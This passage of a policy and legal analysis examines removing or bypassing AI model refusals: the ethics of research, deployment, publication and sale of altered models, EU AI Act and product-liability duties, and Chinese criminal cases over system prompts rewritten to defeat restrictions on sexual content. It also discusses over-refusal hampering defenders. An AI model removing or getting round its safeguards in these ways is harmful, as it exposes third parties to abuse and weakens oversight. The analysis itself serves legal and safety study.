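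The findings apply to one model from 2025. Closed models have improved greatly since then, and open models tend to follow within a year, so each new release needs its own test.

### Research, defence and excessive refusal

Outside researchers have similar reasons to alter models. They may want to test how well a safeguard resists tampering, or what a model can do when it doesn't refuse requests. Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told NPR that models without guardrails can help catch criminals and support cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter, who directs academic research at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre, added that police might use one to simulate possible attacks.

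In July 2026 one of OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face during a test and accessed some of its data. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company turned to a Chinese model because the guardrails on American ones had hampered its defence. The newsletter *When Guardrails Go Wrong* presented the episode as proof that excessive safeguards can hurt defenders while an open model helps them.

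This is good evidence against badly adjusted safeguards, but it doesn't show that defenders need models with no refusals. Neither account describes the Chinese model as altered, and the engineer who complained about Anthropic's safeguards finished his repair with ordinary open models. A security team should probably try an unmodified model that permits the work before removing all refusals from another.

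Over-refusal can be corrected selectively. A hospital that wants frank answers about overdoses, for example, can fine-tune a model to answer those questions and keep its refusals about weapons. Removing all refusals is quicker, but it also removes safeguards unrelated to the problem.

The developer of the software in the Financial Times test raised a more general objection with NPR. He said that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, and that if only powerful people had unrestricted models, this would "lock in power structure forever". This is a reasonable argument for open weights and for limits on what companies may refuse. It is less persuasive as an argument for removing every refusal, since letting strangers get help with chemical attacks makes few people freer.

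### The case against removal

The main argument against removal is that nobody can limit who benefits from it. NPR cites a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a building. It also cites a cybercrime forum user who recommended removal software to someone planning scam calls. Both examples are anecdotes, and the first rests only on the person's own claim. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* adds that criminals increasingly use uncensored models to run malicious services.

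10a Labs studied published software rather than individual users. It found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended altered models, and classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious. The others could serve lawful or harmful purposes. These figures are weak evidence about private use, which leaves no public record, but they suggest that misuse is not rare.

Altered models may also encourage people who have harmful plans, which a search engine doesn't do even when it supplies the same facts. Hunter described some that responded to a plan for a bomb with cheerful enthusiasm, and worried about how this would affect someone with no other social contact.

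Defenders of publication reply that if an amateur can remove a model's refusals in ten minutes, one more altered copy on Hugging Face hardly changes what criminals can get. This argument is strong for determined attackers but weaker for everyone else, because 10a Labs found that new applications followed ease of use more closely than the number of altered models. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The rise began before the surge in altered models, as ready-to-run copies became more available. The timing doesn't prove cause, but it suggests that a person who packages an altered model for easy use adds to the risk even if similar models already exist.

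The risk also depends on how capable the model is. An old, small model without refusals may contain little dangerous information, while a much stronger one could give attackers real help. Because of this difference, it is hard to justify condemning all removal, and anyone who alters a model has reason to test it before passing it on.

### Four acts that need separate judgements

Someone can remove a model's refusals for private research, deploy the altered model, publish its weights, or sell either the removal or access to the result. People arguing over "uncensored" models often treat these four acts as one, but the five questions used for other bypasses have different answers for each.

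| | Private research | Deployment | Publication | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose safeguard? | The developer's design, on the researcher's copy | The same, though the operator now controls what users meet | The same, but the publisher also decides for later users | The developer's design, removed for customers |
| Who gave permission? | The licence, if it allows removal | The licence, and any client or employer whose system it is | The licence and the hosting site | The licence; customers can't consent for outsiders |
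| What purpose? | A study with a defined question | The needs of known users | Whatever each downloader wants | Profit for the seller; customers' purposes vary |
| What was released? | Findings only | Answers | A lasting copy of the model | Answers, if the seller hosts it; otherwise a lasting copy |
| Who bears the risk? | Mostly the researcher | Users and people they might harm | Strangers anywhere | Customers and strangers |

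Removing a model's refusals for private research is usually proper. It breaches no term of the Apache 2.0 licence. If Llama 4's policy forbids it, the breach resembles that of a customer who jailbreaks a hosted model and keeps the answer private. The researcher should still keep the altered weights secure and delete them when the study ends, because a leak would amount to publication. If the model can produce images, the researcher also needs to consider the criminal law on child abuse material.

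Deployment can be proper too, but it requires more work. The ACM code requires an engineer to test the altered model again, and she may also have legal duties as a modifier under European Union law. Other safeguards can replace some of what she removed. A model that only a hospital's toxicologists can use, with logs and a narrow purpose, may be safer than an unaltered chatbot open to everyone. Removing refusals from a public chatbot without adding other safeguards is very hard to defend. An operator can also be prosecuted without altering any weights. Courts in China have criminally convicted people for rewriting system prompts.

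Publishing the altered weights needs the strongest justification because the publisher can't reverse it or choose who benefits. Good intentions count for little because they don't limit what others do with the model. A scientist who wants others to check her work can publish her results and share the weights privately with people she has reason to trust. Publishing the weights may be acceptable if she has tested the altered model and found that it adds nothing dangerous to what was already available. Without such a test, publishing a capable model probably breaches the ACM's duty to avoid harm, even if the licence allows it.

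Whether selling an altered model is worse than giving it away depends on how much control the seller keeps. A company that hosts the model can identify its customers, limit what they do and close their accounts, none of which is possible after free publication. With those checks, selling access to authorised security testers resembles the vetted programmes that AI developers run themselves. A seller who takes payment from anyone without asking who they are gives up that advantage. Under the ACM code, not knowing the customers doesn't excuse that seller, just as it doesn't excuse someone who sells jailbreaks through a broker.

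## European Union duties on those who modify a model

Someone whose licence lets her remove a model's refusals may still have duties or liability under European Union law. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on the "provider", broadly the person or company that develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer", who uses a system professionally, has lighter duties. Someone who alters another company's product can become a provider herself, and the test differs between high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Even if she doesn't become a provider, two newer laws can make her liable. One bans AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material, and has applied since 2 December 2026. The other is a directive on defective products, which applies from 9 December.

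### Changing a high-risk system

High-risk AI systems include those that companies and public bodies use for certain sensitive tasks, such as sorting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or deciding which emergency patients to treat first. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, someone other than the original provider takes on a provider's duties by putting their own name on a high-risk system already on the market, making a "substantial modification" to one that remains high-risk afterwards, or changing the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

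A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it when assessing the system against the Act's requirements, and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's purpose. Suppose a recruitment agency buys a program that ranks applicants, then disables a filter that kept health information out of the rankings. If the original provider relied on that filter in its assessment, the agency has probably become the provider. If the agency only adjusted the filter within limits the original provider had planned for, it remains a deployer.

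Removing the refusals from a general chatbot does not by itself meet any of these conditions, because it does not make the chatbot high-risk. A hospital that removes the refusals and then uses the chatbot for emergency triage does become a provider, but it would have become one even if it had left the refusals in place.

The new provider has to manage the system's risks, keep technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment. The original provider no longer has a provider's duties for that system, but it must help the new one. The Digital Omnibus on AI, amendments that took effect in July 2026, specifies this help. According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original provider must supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It doesn't have to do any of this if it clearly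 specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer can therefore add that condition to its terms and leave the modifier to assess a model she didn't build without its help.

Few of those who modify a model need to comply yet. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028. The Commission's AI Office is drafting guidelines on substantial modification.

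### The one-third threshold for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many different tasks. The Act left open who is responsible when somebody fine-tunes one, as the law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Under guidelines the European Commission (2025) issued that July, a modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if her changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes as the core test. As a rule of thumb, the Commission presumes a significant change if the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

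Engineers commonly estimate training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Parameters are a model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, the size of the Llama 3.3 that the Financial Times altered, and suppose that its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

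6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

| | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Small fine-tuning job | 10 million | 4.2 × 10^18 |

The small job in the table falls short of the threshold by a factor of 500,000. To reach the threshold, the modifier would have to train the whole model on another five trillion tokens, which is far beyond the means of hobbyists and most companies. Some ways of removing refusals need much less training than that job, or none.

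Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that a modifier who neither knows the original model's compute nor can estimate it should use a fallback threshold. This is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. The Act presumes that a model above 10^25 operations has systemic risk, meaning the potential for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The example model is below that level, so its fallback threshold would normally be about 3.3 × 10^22. The modifier's ten million tokens would still be about 8,000 times too few to reach it.

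This fallback is about 63 times stricter than the ordinary test for the same model, so modifiers have good reason to look up the original figures. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* presents the fallback numbers as if they applied to everyone. A company relying on this summary could wrongly conclude that it had become a provider.

### Whether removing every refusal is a "significant change"

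Removing every refusal from the example model does not make someone its provider under the compute test, but it could under the broader test, since compute is only an indication. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission wants a case-by-case assessment. Since removal leaves a model's abilities largely intact, a regulator would have to argue that its systemic risk had changed. That argument is weak for a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, but reasonable for a much larger one whose refusals were an important part of its developer's case for release.

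The Commission's closest guidance favours the modifier. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Read literally, this makes the indicative figure decisive. But the Commission does not appear to have considered safeguard removal specifically, and neither the FAQ nor the guidelines bind a court. It is also unclear whether the Commission has revised the guidelines. Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose models to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the originals were published, but that date may be an error.

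The threshold is a poor measure of danger because it is based only on how much training a modifier adds, regardless of any safeguards she removes. It does spare the many businesses that fine-tune models for ordinary purposes from a provider's duties, and lowering it would achieve little. Below the systemic-risk level, a modifier who becomes a provider only has to document her changes, summarise her training data and adopt a copyright policy, all limited to the modification. Documenting a model that explains how to disperse chlorine gas does not make it safer. The duties that deal with serious harm apply only to systemic-risk models, and a modifier who becomes the provider of one must meet all of them and notify the Commission.

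Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the threshold applies only to downstream modifiers, and that further training by the original developer, or on its behalf, remains part of the same model's life cycle. If Google weakened the refusals of one of its own models, it would remain responsible for the result, however little compute it used.

### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

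Most people who remove refusals fall below the threshold, so the EU relies mainly on the original developers to make their safeguards hard to remove. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how they can do this. Developers can choose to sign the Code and use it to show that they comply with the Act, but those that don't sign must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models, so it would not normally cover the 70-billion-parameter example.

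Signatories agree to use safeguards robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure, and the Code gives jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks as examples. They must also take account of how they release the model. This requirement matters for open weights, because a developer could hardly call a model's refusals robust if an amateur can remove them in ten minutes. The developer would need to rely on another safeguard, such as keeping dangerous material out of the training data, or show that the model is acceptably safe without refusals, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss.

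The Code also requires developers to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the developer searched early for suitable evaluators and couldn't appoint any. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, so these evaluators don't need to jailbreak the model to learn what it can do.

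Signatories promise not to retaliate legally or technically against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings. This covers both parts of the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Other people who find a jailbreak have no fixed limit on how long publication can be delayed.

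The weakness of this protection is that companies choose the evaluators, though they must publish the criteria they use. An outsider who jailbreaks a model from an ordinary account can't clearly claim the protection, even if acting in good faith.

### The ban on intimate images and child abuse material

The December ban applies regardless of how much compute a modifier used. It covers placing on the market, putting into service or using two kinds of AI system. The first "generates or manipulates realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person in sexually explicit activities. The person's consent makes this lawful only if the consent is "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". The second generates or manipulates child sexual abuse material, "except where a 'without right' defence applies under national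 law".

A supplier breaks the ban if the system is intended to make the material, as with a "nudification" app that undresses people in photographs. A supplier also breaks it if the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards". Those measures must reliably prevent the system from producing the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct any misuse that people observe or report. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the standard as "reasonable, proportionate and effective", but those words are not in the final article.

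The recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which explain the amendments, list refusal training, filters and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Someone who removes an image generator's refusals and offers it to the public has therefore removed one of the measures her own defence would depend on.

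| Conduct | Position under the ban |
|---|---|
| Offering an app designed to undress people without consent | Banned |
| Offering an image generator after removing its safeguards | Banned if the prohibited output is foreseeable and reproducible and nothing adequate replaces them |
| Bypassing a generator's safeguards at work in order to make the prohibited images | Banned |
| Using a badly protected generator at work for lawful pictures | Allowed |
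| Publishing altered weights with no application around them | Unclear |

The third and fourth rows show that the ban on use depends on purpose. A graphic designer doesn't break it by getting past a filter to make a lawful picture, or by producing a prohibited image by accident. The ban also matters little for a text-only chatbot, because it concerns images, video, audio and similar material, and the directive that defines child abuse material for this purpose deals with visual depictions and live performances.

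The last row is uncertain because the ban applies to an AI *system*, and a file of weights becomes a system only when somebody adds the software people need to use it. Henrik Alexandersson, a Swedish blogger critical of the ban, notes in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (2026) that the Act's usual exemption for open-source systems doesn't apply to banned practices, but that it isn't obvious whether the ban covers someone who distributes only the weights. In *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), a policy brief on sexual deepfakes of politicians, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues asked the EU to bring the misuse of open-weight models within the rules. A publisher who provides a ready-to-run demonstration with the weights has a much weaker argument that she supplied only a model.

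It is also unclear how much the phrase "significant technical modification" protects the original developer. If removing an open image model's safeguards takes a few minutes with free software, a regulator could call the change technically trivial, and the developer would then have to guard against it. The developer could reply that the result is significant even if the change took little effort. The regulator's reading fits the word "technical" better, but it might make some open releases impossible, and lawmakers evidently expected open releases to continue. They wrote that corrective measures after someone circumvents a safeguard need only be reasonable given how the developer distributes the system, and gave open-source releases as an example.

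Some image tools will undress a woman without being modified. AI Forensics, a European watchdog, tested nine leading image tools on Hugging Face before the ban applied and found that seven would do this in response to a plain prompt, as Stan (2026) reported in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. A supplier whose tool still does this can hardly argue that the output is unforeseeable.

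### Testers and private users under the ban

The recitals include red-teaming and evaluation among the activities for which a "without right" defence may permit generating child abuse material, if the purpose is to check that a system complies with the ban. But the defence must exist in national law, and prosecutors can still bring criminal charges. A tester in a country without a clear defence is in much the same position as a British tester without authorisation, and cannot rely on the recitals as permission.

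The ban includes no such defence for intimate images of adults. A red team that deliberately makes a fake nude of an identifiable woman to test a released product uses the system for the prohibited purpose, even if it deletes the image immediately. It can avoid the problem by using the likeness of a volunteer who has given explicit consent. A developer testing its own system before release faces less legal risk, because the Act generally excludes research and testing at that stage.

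The ban probably doesn't apply to private individuals, although Alexandersson writes that it does. The ban on use applies to deployers, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity. The Omnibus didn't change that definition. Making such images at home may well be a crime under national law, however.

Breaches can lead to fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban, and people can complain to them or go to court. The Commission has published draft guidelines, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027. The final version could settle whether weights alone are covered and how much modification counts as significant.

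The ban has had little visible effect so far. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, but the ban was then only a day old, which is too soon to judge it. A more lasting problem is that, as Shultz and colleagues found, most of the harm occurs on small sites, often outside the EU, whose owners may be hard to identify or fine. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to stop such apps from spreading through their services. Pressing those companies may achieve more than fining site owners who never pay.

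### Product liability for modifiers

Someone injured by an altered model may be able to get compensation under the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, though not under the AI Act. The directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't careless. It applies, through each member state's national law, to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

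Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. If product-safety rules already define a substantial modification for that product, the same definition applies. If they don't, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. Neither condition depends on compute, so a modifier who uses far less compute than the AI Act's threshold can still be liable as a manufacturer.

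Removing every refusal from a public chatbot very probably increases the risk. The condition about foresight is harder to meet, because careful developers foresee such changes. A modifier of gpt-oss, for example, might argue that OpenAI's tests before release had already covered her change. A court should be reluctant to accept this argument, because a developer's more careful study of possible abuse would then strengthen the abuser's defence. "Foreseen" makes more sense if it refers to changes that the manufacturer planned for and considered safe.

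A modifier can avoid liability by showing that the defect was in a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. For example, a company that removed a model's refusals about medicines might not be liable if a flaw in the original software corrupted a customer's files.

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts an altered model and receives nothing for it is probably exempt if the licence is open enough. A model under Apache 2.0 is much more likely to qualify than one under Meta's older, restrictive Llama licences. A company that builds the hobbyist's model into a paid product can be liable for its defects, while the hobbyist remains exempt. The start-up that charges $20 a month for access to models without refusals could not use the exemption. Supplying software in exchange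 for personal data can also count as commercial.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and certain losses of property or data. They don't need to have been customers, so the directive gives injured outsiders a claim similar to the one Sharma wants them to have against AI engineers. They must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, although courts can presume either in some technically difficult cases. A family whose son harmed himself after an altered chatbot encouraged him has a plausible claim. Causation would be harder to prove for someone poisoned by a user who looked up a recipe on the same chatbot, because the poisoner might have been able to find the recipe elsewhere.

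## Criminal convictions in China for rewriting system prompts

An operator that alters a model in the European Union mainly risks fines and compensation claims. In China, courts have sentenced eight people to prison in two cases over chatbots that produced obscene material. The defendants wrote system prompts for their own services that bypassed the underlying models' restrictions on sexual content. Press reports don't mention any change to a model's weights in either case.

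El País' *China abre la vía judicial para castigar a los creadores* reports that China has some of the world's strictest rules on pornography and that its authorities interpret the term broadly. Many other countries would probably let adults read much of what these services generated. The cases still matter elsewhere because the courts had to decide who produces a model's output when a customer requests it, and the same question would arise over material that is illegal almost everywhere.

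### AlienChat

AlienChat was a companion app whose developers promised emotional support. Users could talk in private to characters they had designed or that other members had published. South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* calls the two developers Wang and Li, which are not their real names. They began work in May 2023 and released the app that June, using a language model from outside China. They promoted the app by ranking popular characters and rewarding the members who created them.

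Some customers complained that the characters often steered conversations towards explicit sex, sometimes with violence or domination. Police arrested Wang and Li in April 2024 after reports from users, and the service closed. By then it had about 116,000 registered users, and 24,000 of them had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan (roughly €445,000).

The police had a random sample of chats examined, according to *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026), a report in the Yangtse Evening Post (扬子晚报). The sample contained 12,495 chats from 150 paying users. The examiners classified 3,618 of the chats (29%) as obscene, and these came from 141 of the users. The defence could point out that most of the chats were not obscene, and the prosecution could point out that nearly every user in the sample had received obscene content. Only about a fifth of registered users paid, so neither figure describes everyone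 who used the app.

In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months. The court found that they had written and modified system prompts to get past the model's ethical limits so that it could continuously produce obscene content. It treated the chat records as electronic works, which meant they could count as obscene material. It also held that the developers knew what the app was producing, had technical control over it and kept taking money.

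Both appealed. In January 2026 the Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court adjourned the case to consider whether experts should explain the technology, and it held a second hearing in May. On 3 December it upheld both sentences but changed the offence from producing obscene material for profit to producing *and disseminating* it for profit.

### Producing or disseminating

Police, prosecutors and judges had disagreed about the offence from the start. 刘 (2026) traces the changes in Wang's case in a Beijing News report, *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*.

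| Stage | Offence |
|---|---|
| Police open the case | Illegal use of an information network |
| Police detain Wang | Producing obscene material for profit |
| Prosecutors approve the arrest | Producing and disseminating; illegal use of a network |
| Police pass the case to prosecutors | Producing; illegal use of a network |
| Prosecutors bring charges | Disseminating |
| District court, September 2025 | Producing |
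| Appeal court, December 2026 | Producing and disseminating |

The district court had ruled out dissemination because each conversation was private. The appeal court evidently disagreed, but the first reports of its judgment came from Wang's lawyer and a defendant's family and didn't give its reasons. The appeal court may have thought that supplying obscene text to thousands of paying strangers is dissemination even if each of them reads something different. That would undermine the privacy argument for any service with many customers. Or it may have reasoned more narrowly that the public ranking of characters helped to spread the material.

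The change made no practical difference to the defendants, because Chinese criminal law punishes both acts under the same article. It matters more to other operators. If dissemination covers private chats, a company could be guilty even if a court decided that its users, or the model's original developer, had produced the material.

### The Yuyao case

A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, convicted six people over a service that was more openly pornographic. The main figure, Zheng, had worked on AI at a large Chinese games company. The fullest account of the case, Legal Daily's (法治日报) *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), reports that Zheng came across a foreign sex chatbot in July 2024 and decided to build something similar. Zheng's team, which included a colleague and people from the internet, launched the product on an overseas platform in January 2025.

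Customers paid to choose a character and have sexual conversations with it, then spent credits on images. They could pay in several ways, including with cryptocurrency, according to Global Times. Police opened an investigation in July 2025 and had arrested all six by September.

The service had generated more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones. Examiners classified more than 9,000 of a random sample of 12,500 stills as obscene, which implies over 266,000 obscene stills in total if the sample was representative. They also checked every animated image and classified more than 5,000 as obscene.

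张 (2026), in *大厂程序员利用AI模型制作淫秽物品牟利 被处有期徒刑*, a China News Service report, announced the sentences on 8 September 2026. Nobody appealed.

| | AlienChat | Yuyao |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Companion chats | Sexual chats and paid images |
| Money taken | 3.63 million yuan | About 170,000 yuan |
| Share of the sample that was obscene | 29% of chats | At least 72% of still images |
| Defendants | Two | Six |
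| Prison sentences | Four years; eighteen months | Three years one month to three years ten months |
| Final offence | Producing and disseminating | Producing |

AlienChat took in more than twenty times as much money, but its main developer's sentence was only two months longer than the longest one in Yuyao. The pornographic purpose of Zheng's service was much clearer, which may explain why the sentences were so close.

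### The substantial-control test

The Yuyao defendants argued that their customers had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. Judge Zhu Zhanglin, who handled the case, told 法治日报 why the court still considered the defendants the producers.

Zhu said that in criminal law, producing obscene material means expressing particular ideas or feelings in it through conception, design or arrangement. People used to do this by writing or editing the material themselves. Zhu thought the law should adapt now that AI can generate it. A model with built-in restrictions is not a criminal tool, but the defendants turned a general tool into one for making obscene material by repeatedly rewriting the system prompts and probing the model's limits until it worked against its design.

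The court accepted that customers took part, but found that they acted entirely within a technical framework the defendants had built beforehand. It concluded that the defendants had substantial control over the output and that their conduct had a direct causal link to the obscene content.

This test covers too much unless it also requires that the operator intended the result, or knew about it and carried on. Every company that builds a chatbot creates the framework in which its customers act. An airline that writes a system prompt for its booking assistant has substantial control in the same sense, but it would be absurd to call it the producer of an obscene story that a passenger coaxed out of the assistant. The Yuyao defendants, by contrast, had used their control to make obscene output reliable and then sold it by the image.

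Zhu also rejected a defence of "technological neutrality", the idea that someone who supplies a tool with lawful uses isn't responsible for what others do with it. The rejection is convincing for Yuyao, because the defendants had spent months making their tool less neutral, but less so for AlienChat, because most of the sampled chats were not obscene and people could use the app for ordinary companionship.

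The judge was more cautious about punishment. AI can produce thousands of images with one click, so sentences based on the number of items may overstate an offender's guilt. Zhu wanted courts to consider the actual harm and to distinguish mass generation from generation on request, and public distribution from closed conversations.

### The case for the AlienChat developers

Wang's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, told the South China Morning Post that Wang never meant to build a pornographic chatbot and had edited the prompt to make the model more intelligent and better at meeting users' emotional needs. This explanation is somewhat plausible, since a companion that breaks off whenever a conversation turns intimate is a poor product. But the part of the prompt that Zhou quoted to the newspaper expressly anticipated sexual content, so it is hard to argue that the results surprised the developers, even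 if they mainly wanted livelier characters.

Zhou also said that foreign models of the time tended to produce pornographic replies anyway, and that technical experts had supported this in their evidence. If they were right, the rewritten prompt caused less of the output than the district court believed. According to El País, the court answered that the model should not have produced sexual content *continuously* without the changes. A model that occasionally produces such content is different from a service that customers can rely on for it. Zhou's argument also works against the defence in one way, because a developer who knows that a model tends to produce illegal material has more reason to add a filter.

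Zhou's point about harm is better. He asked how anyone had suffered when the chats were private and adults could stop whenever they liked. An unnamed Chinese analyst replied that a service designed to supply explicit material disrupts public order even if each chat is private. The analyst was assuming that obscenity is harmful in itself, which is a premise of Chinese law that many readers elsewhere won't share. Zhou thought regulators should have given a start-up that had not built the underlying model a warning or a chance to correct the problem before anyone turned to criminal law.

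Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, objected to treating developers as producers. Yan argued that they supplied a tool and at most helped users to generate pornography, and that it was questionable to punish helpers when the users were not charged. The courts avoided this difficulty by treating the developers as the main offenders. The offence also requires a profit motive, which the users lacked, so the decision not to charge them is little evidence of who produced the material. Yan's objection still matters for cases in which the developer did less. Someone who sells a general writing assistant and does nothing to encourage obscene use looks much more like a helper than Zheng did.

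### Was the bypass itself a crime?

No court in these cases convicted anyone of bypassing a safeguard. An operator who rewrites a prompt so that a model will swear or speak frankly about drug overdoses has not produced obscene material. An operator who sold obscene chats using a model with no restrictions on sexual content would not have bypassed anything, but could well be convicted on the Yuyao court's reasoning, having designed the service and controlled what it sold.

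The AlienChat developers rewrote system prompts to bypass restrictions, which was very strong evidence against them. It showed control, because the new prompts changed what every customer could get, and intent, because people don't repeatedly rewrite a prompt to defeat a restriction by accident. It also supported causation, because the original restrictions were there to stop this kind of output. According to 刘 of the Beijing News, the finding about prompts was one of the main reasons the district court convicted the developers of producing the material.

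The Yuyao court went a little further, holding that a provider who uses technical means to break through a model's safety restrictions, and so outputs obscene content, has "produced" that content. Rewriting a prompt can therefore be how someone commits the offence, although whether it is lawful depends on what comes out and why.

AlienChat's developers were entitled to write their own system prompt, but they used it to defeat restrictions that the model's maker had trained into the model. Anyone else using the same model still met those restrictions, as with an ordinary jailbreak. Within the app, though, the change applied to every customer for as long as the prompt was in place, which makes it closer to removal. In China, a system prompt edit that an engineer may regard as routine configuration can be the central evidence in a criminal trial.

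The convictions did not depend on stolen access or a breach of the model maker's terms, whereas Microsoft's civil suit against sellers of bypassed access relied heavily on stolen keys. Having a valid, paid account would give an operator a good defence to much of Microsoft's complaint, but it would not be a defence to the charge in Yuyao.

### The Supreme People's Court opinion

China has no dedicated AI law. On 7 September 2026 its highest court issued an opinion of 24 articles to guide lower courts in applying existing law to AI, according to National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes*. 张 reports that the opinion directs courts to hold people criminally responsible for using AI to produce, sell or disseminate obscene material if their conduct amounts to a crime. That instruction restates existing law, creates no offence of bypassing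 a safeguard, and leaves the meaning of "producing" to the courts that try such cases.

Both sides can cite the general principles in the official text of 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026). The court calls for severe punishment of deliberate crimes committed with AI, but it also wants judges to treat innovative conduct in AI research and applications with caution, punish only what the law already forbids, and keep sentences proportionate. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, stressed both points in *以人为本智能向善* (2026), an article in the court system's newspaper, 人民法院报.

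The principle on innovation would give Zheng's team little help, because the team copied an existing kind of sex chatbot. AlienChat's developers had a better claim to it, but the appeal court upheld their sentences three months after the opinion appeared, so the principle evidently didn't help them.

Some of the opinion's civil rules use a similar idea of control. In copyright cases, a defendant can't escape liability merely because AI generated the content. In *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, a China Youth Daily report (刘, 2026), Judge Li Jian explained that liability should match each party's ability to control the output and its duty of care. Courts should consider what each party did during generation, what precautions it took, who supplied the training data and who profited. These factors are more precise than the Yuyao court's reference to a framework, and criminal courts could usefully borrow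 them.

Under Article 7, a user who maliciously prompts a service to generate content that harms someone's reputation or privacy is liable. The operator is also liable if the victim notifies it and it fails to take timely action, such as blocking the prompts. This supports the sensible view that the substantial-control test should not make an operator that keeps its safeguards working responsible for every customer who gets past them, although a civil rule about injured individuals doesn't decide an obscenity case.

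According to 人民法院报's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), the court's judicial committee also wanted judges to restrain profit-seeking by developers and providers and make them take more responsibility for safety. That policy would clearly apply to an operator who weakens a safeguard to attract customers.

### Duties to keep safeguards and labels

Chinese regulators had already made companies responsible for safeguards. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023, two months after AlienChat's release and eight months before the arrests. They make providers responsible for information security, and Article 9 gives providers the legal responsibilities of a *producer* of online content. The courts later reached a similar conclusion, though a regulatory duty doesn't by itself make someone guilty of a crime.

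Later standards are more specific. The South China Morning Post reports that they require filters against illegal and harmful information, and models that refuse questions clearly intended to elicit it. A provider in China who disables such a filter may therefore breach a regulatory duty even if nobody receives an obscene reply. Most companies elsewhere have a similar duty only under a contract or for particular kinds of system.

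China's most direct ban on tampering concerns labels. The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 2025, require visible or embedded marks that identify material as AI-generated. Article 10 forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide these labels, or to provide tools or services that help others do so. A label doesn't limit what a model will do, so it isn't quite a safeguard in the way a refusal or filter is. But under this rule the removal itself is the breach, which many people wrongly assume is also true in the obscenity cases. Someone who sells software for stripping labels can break the rule even if the pictures are harmless.

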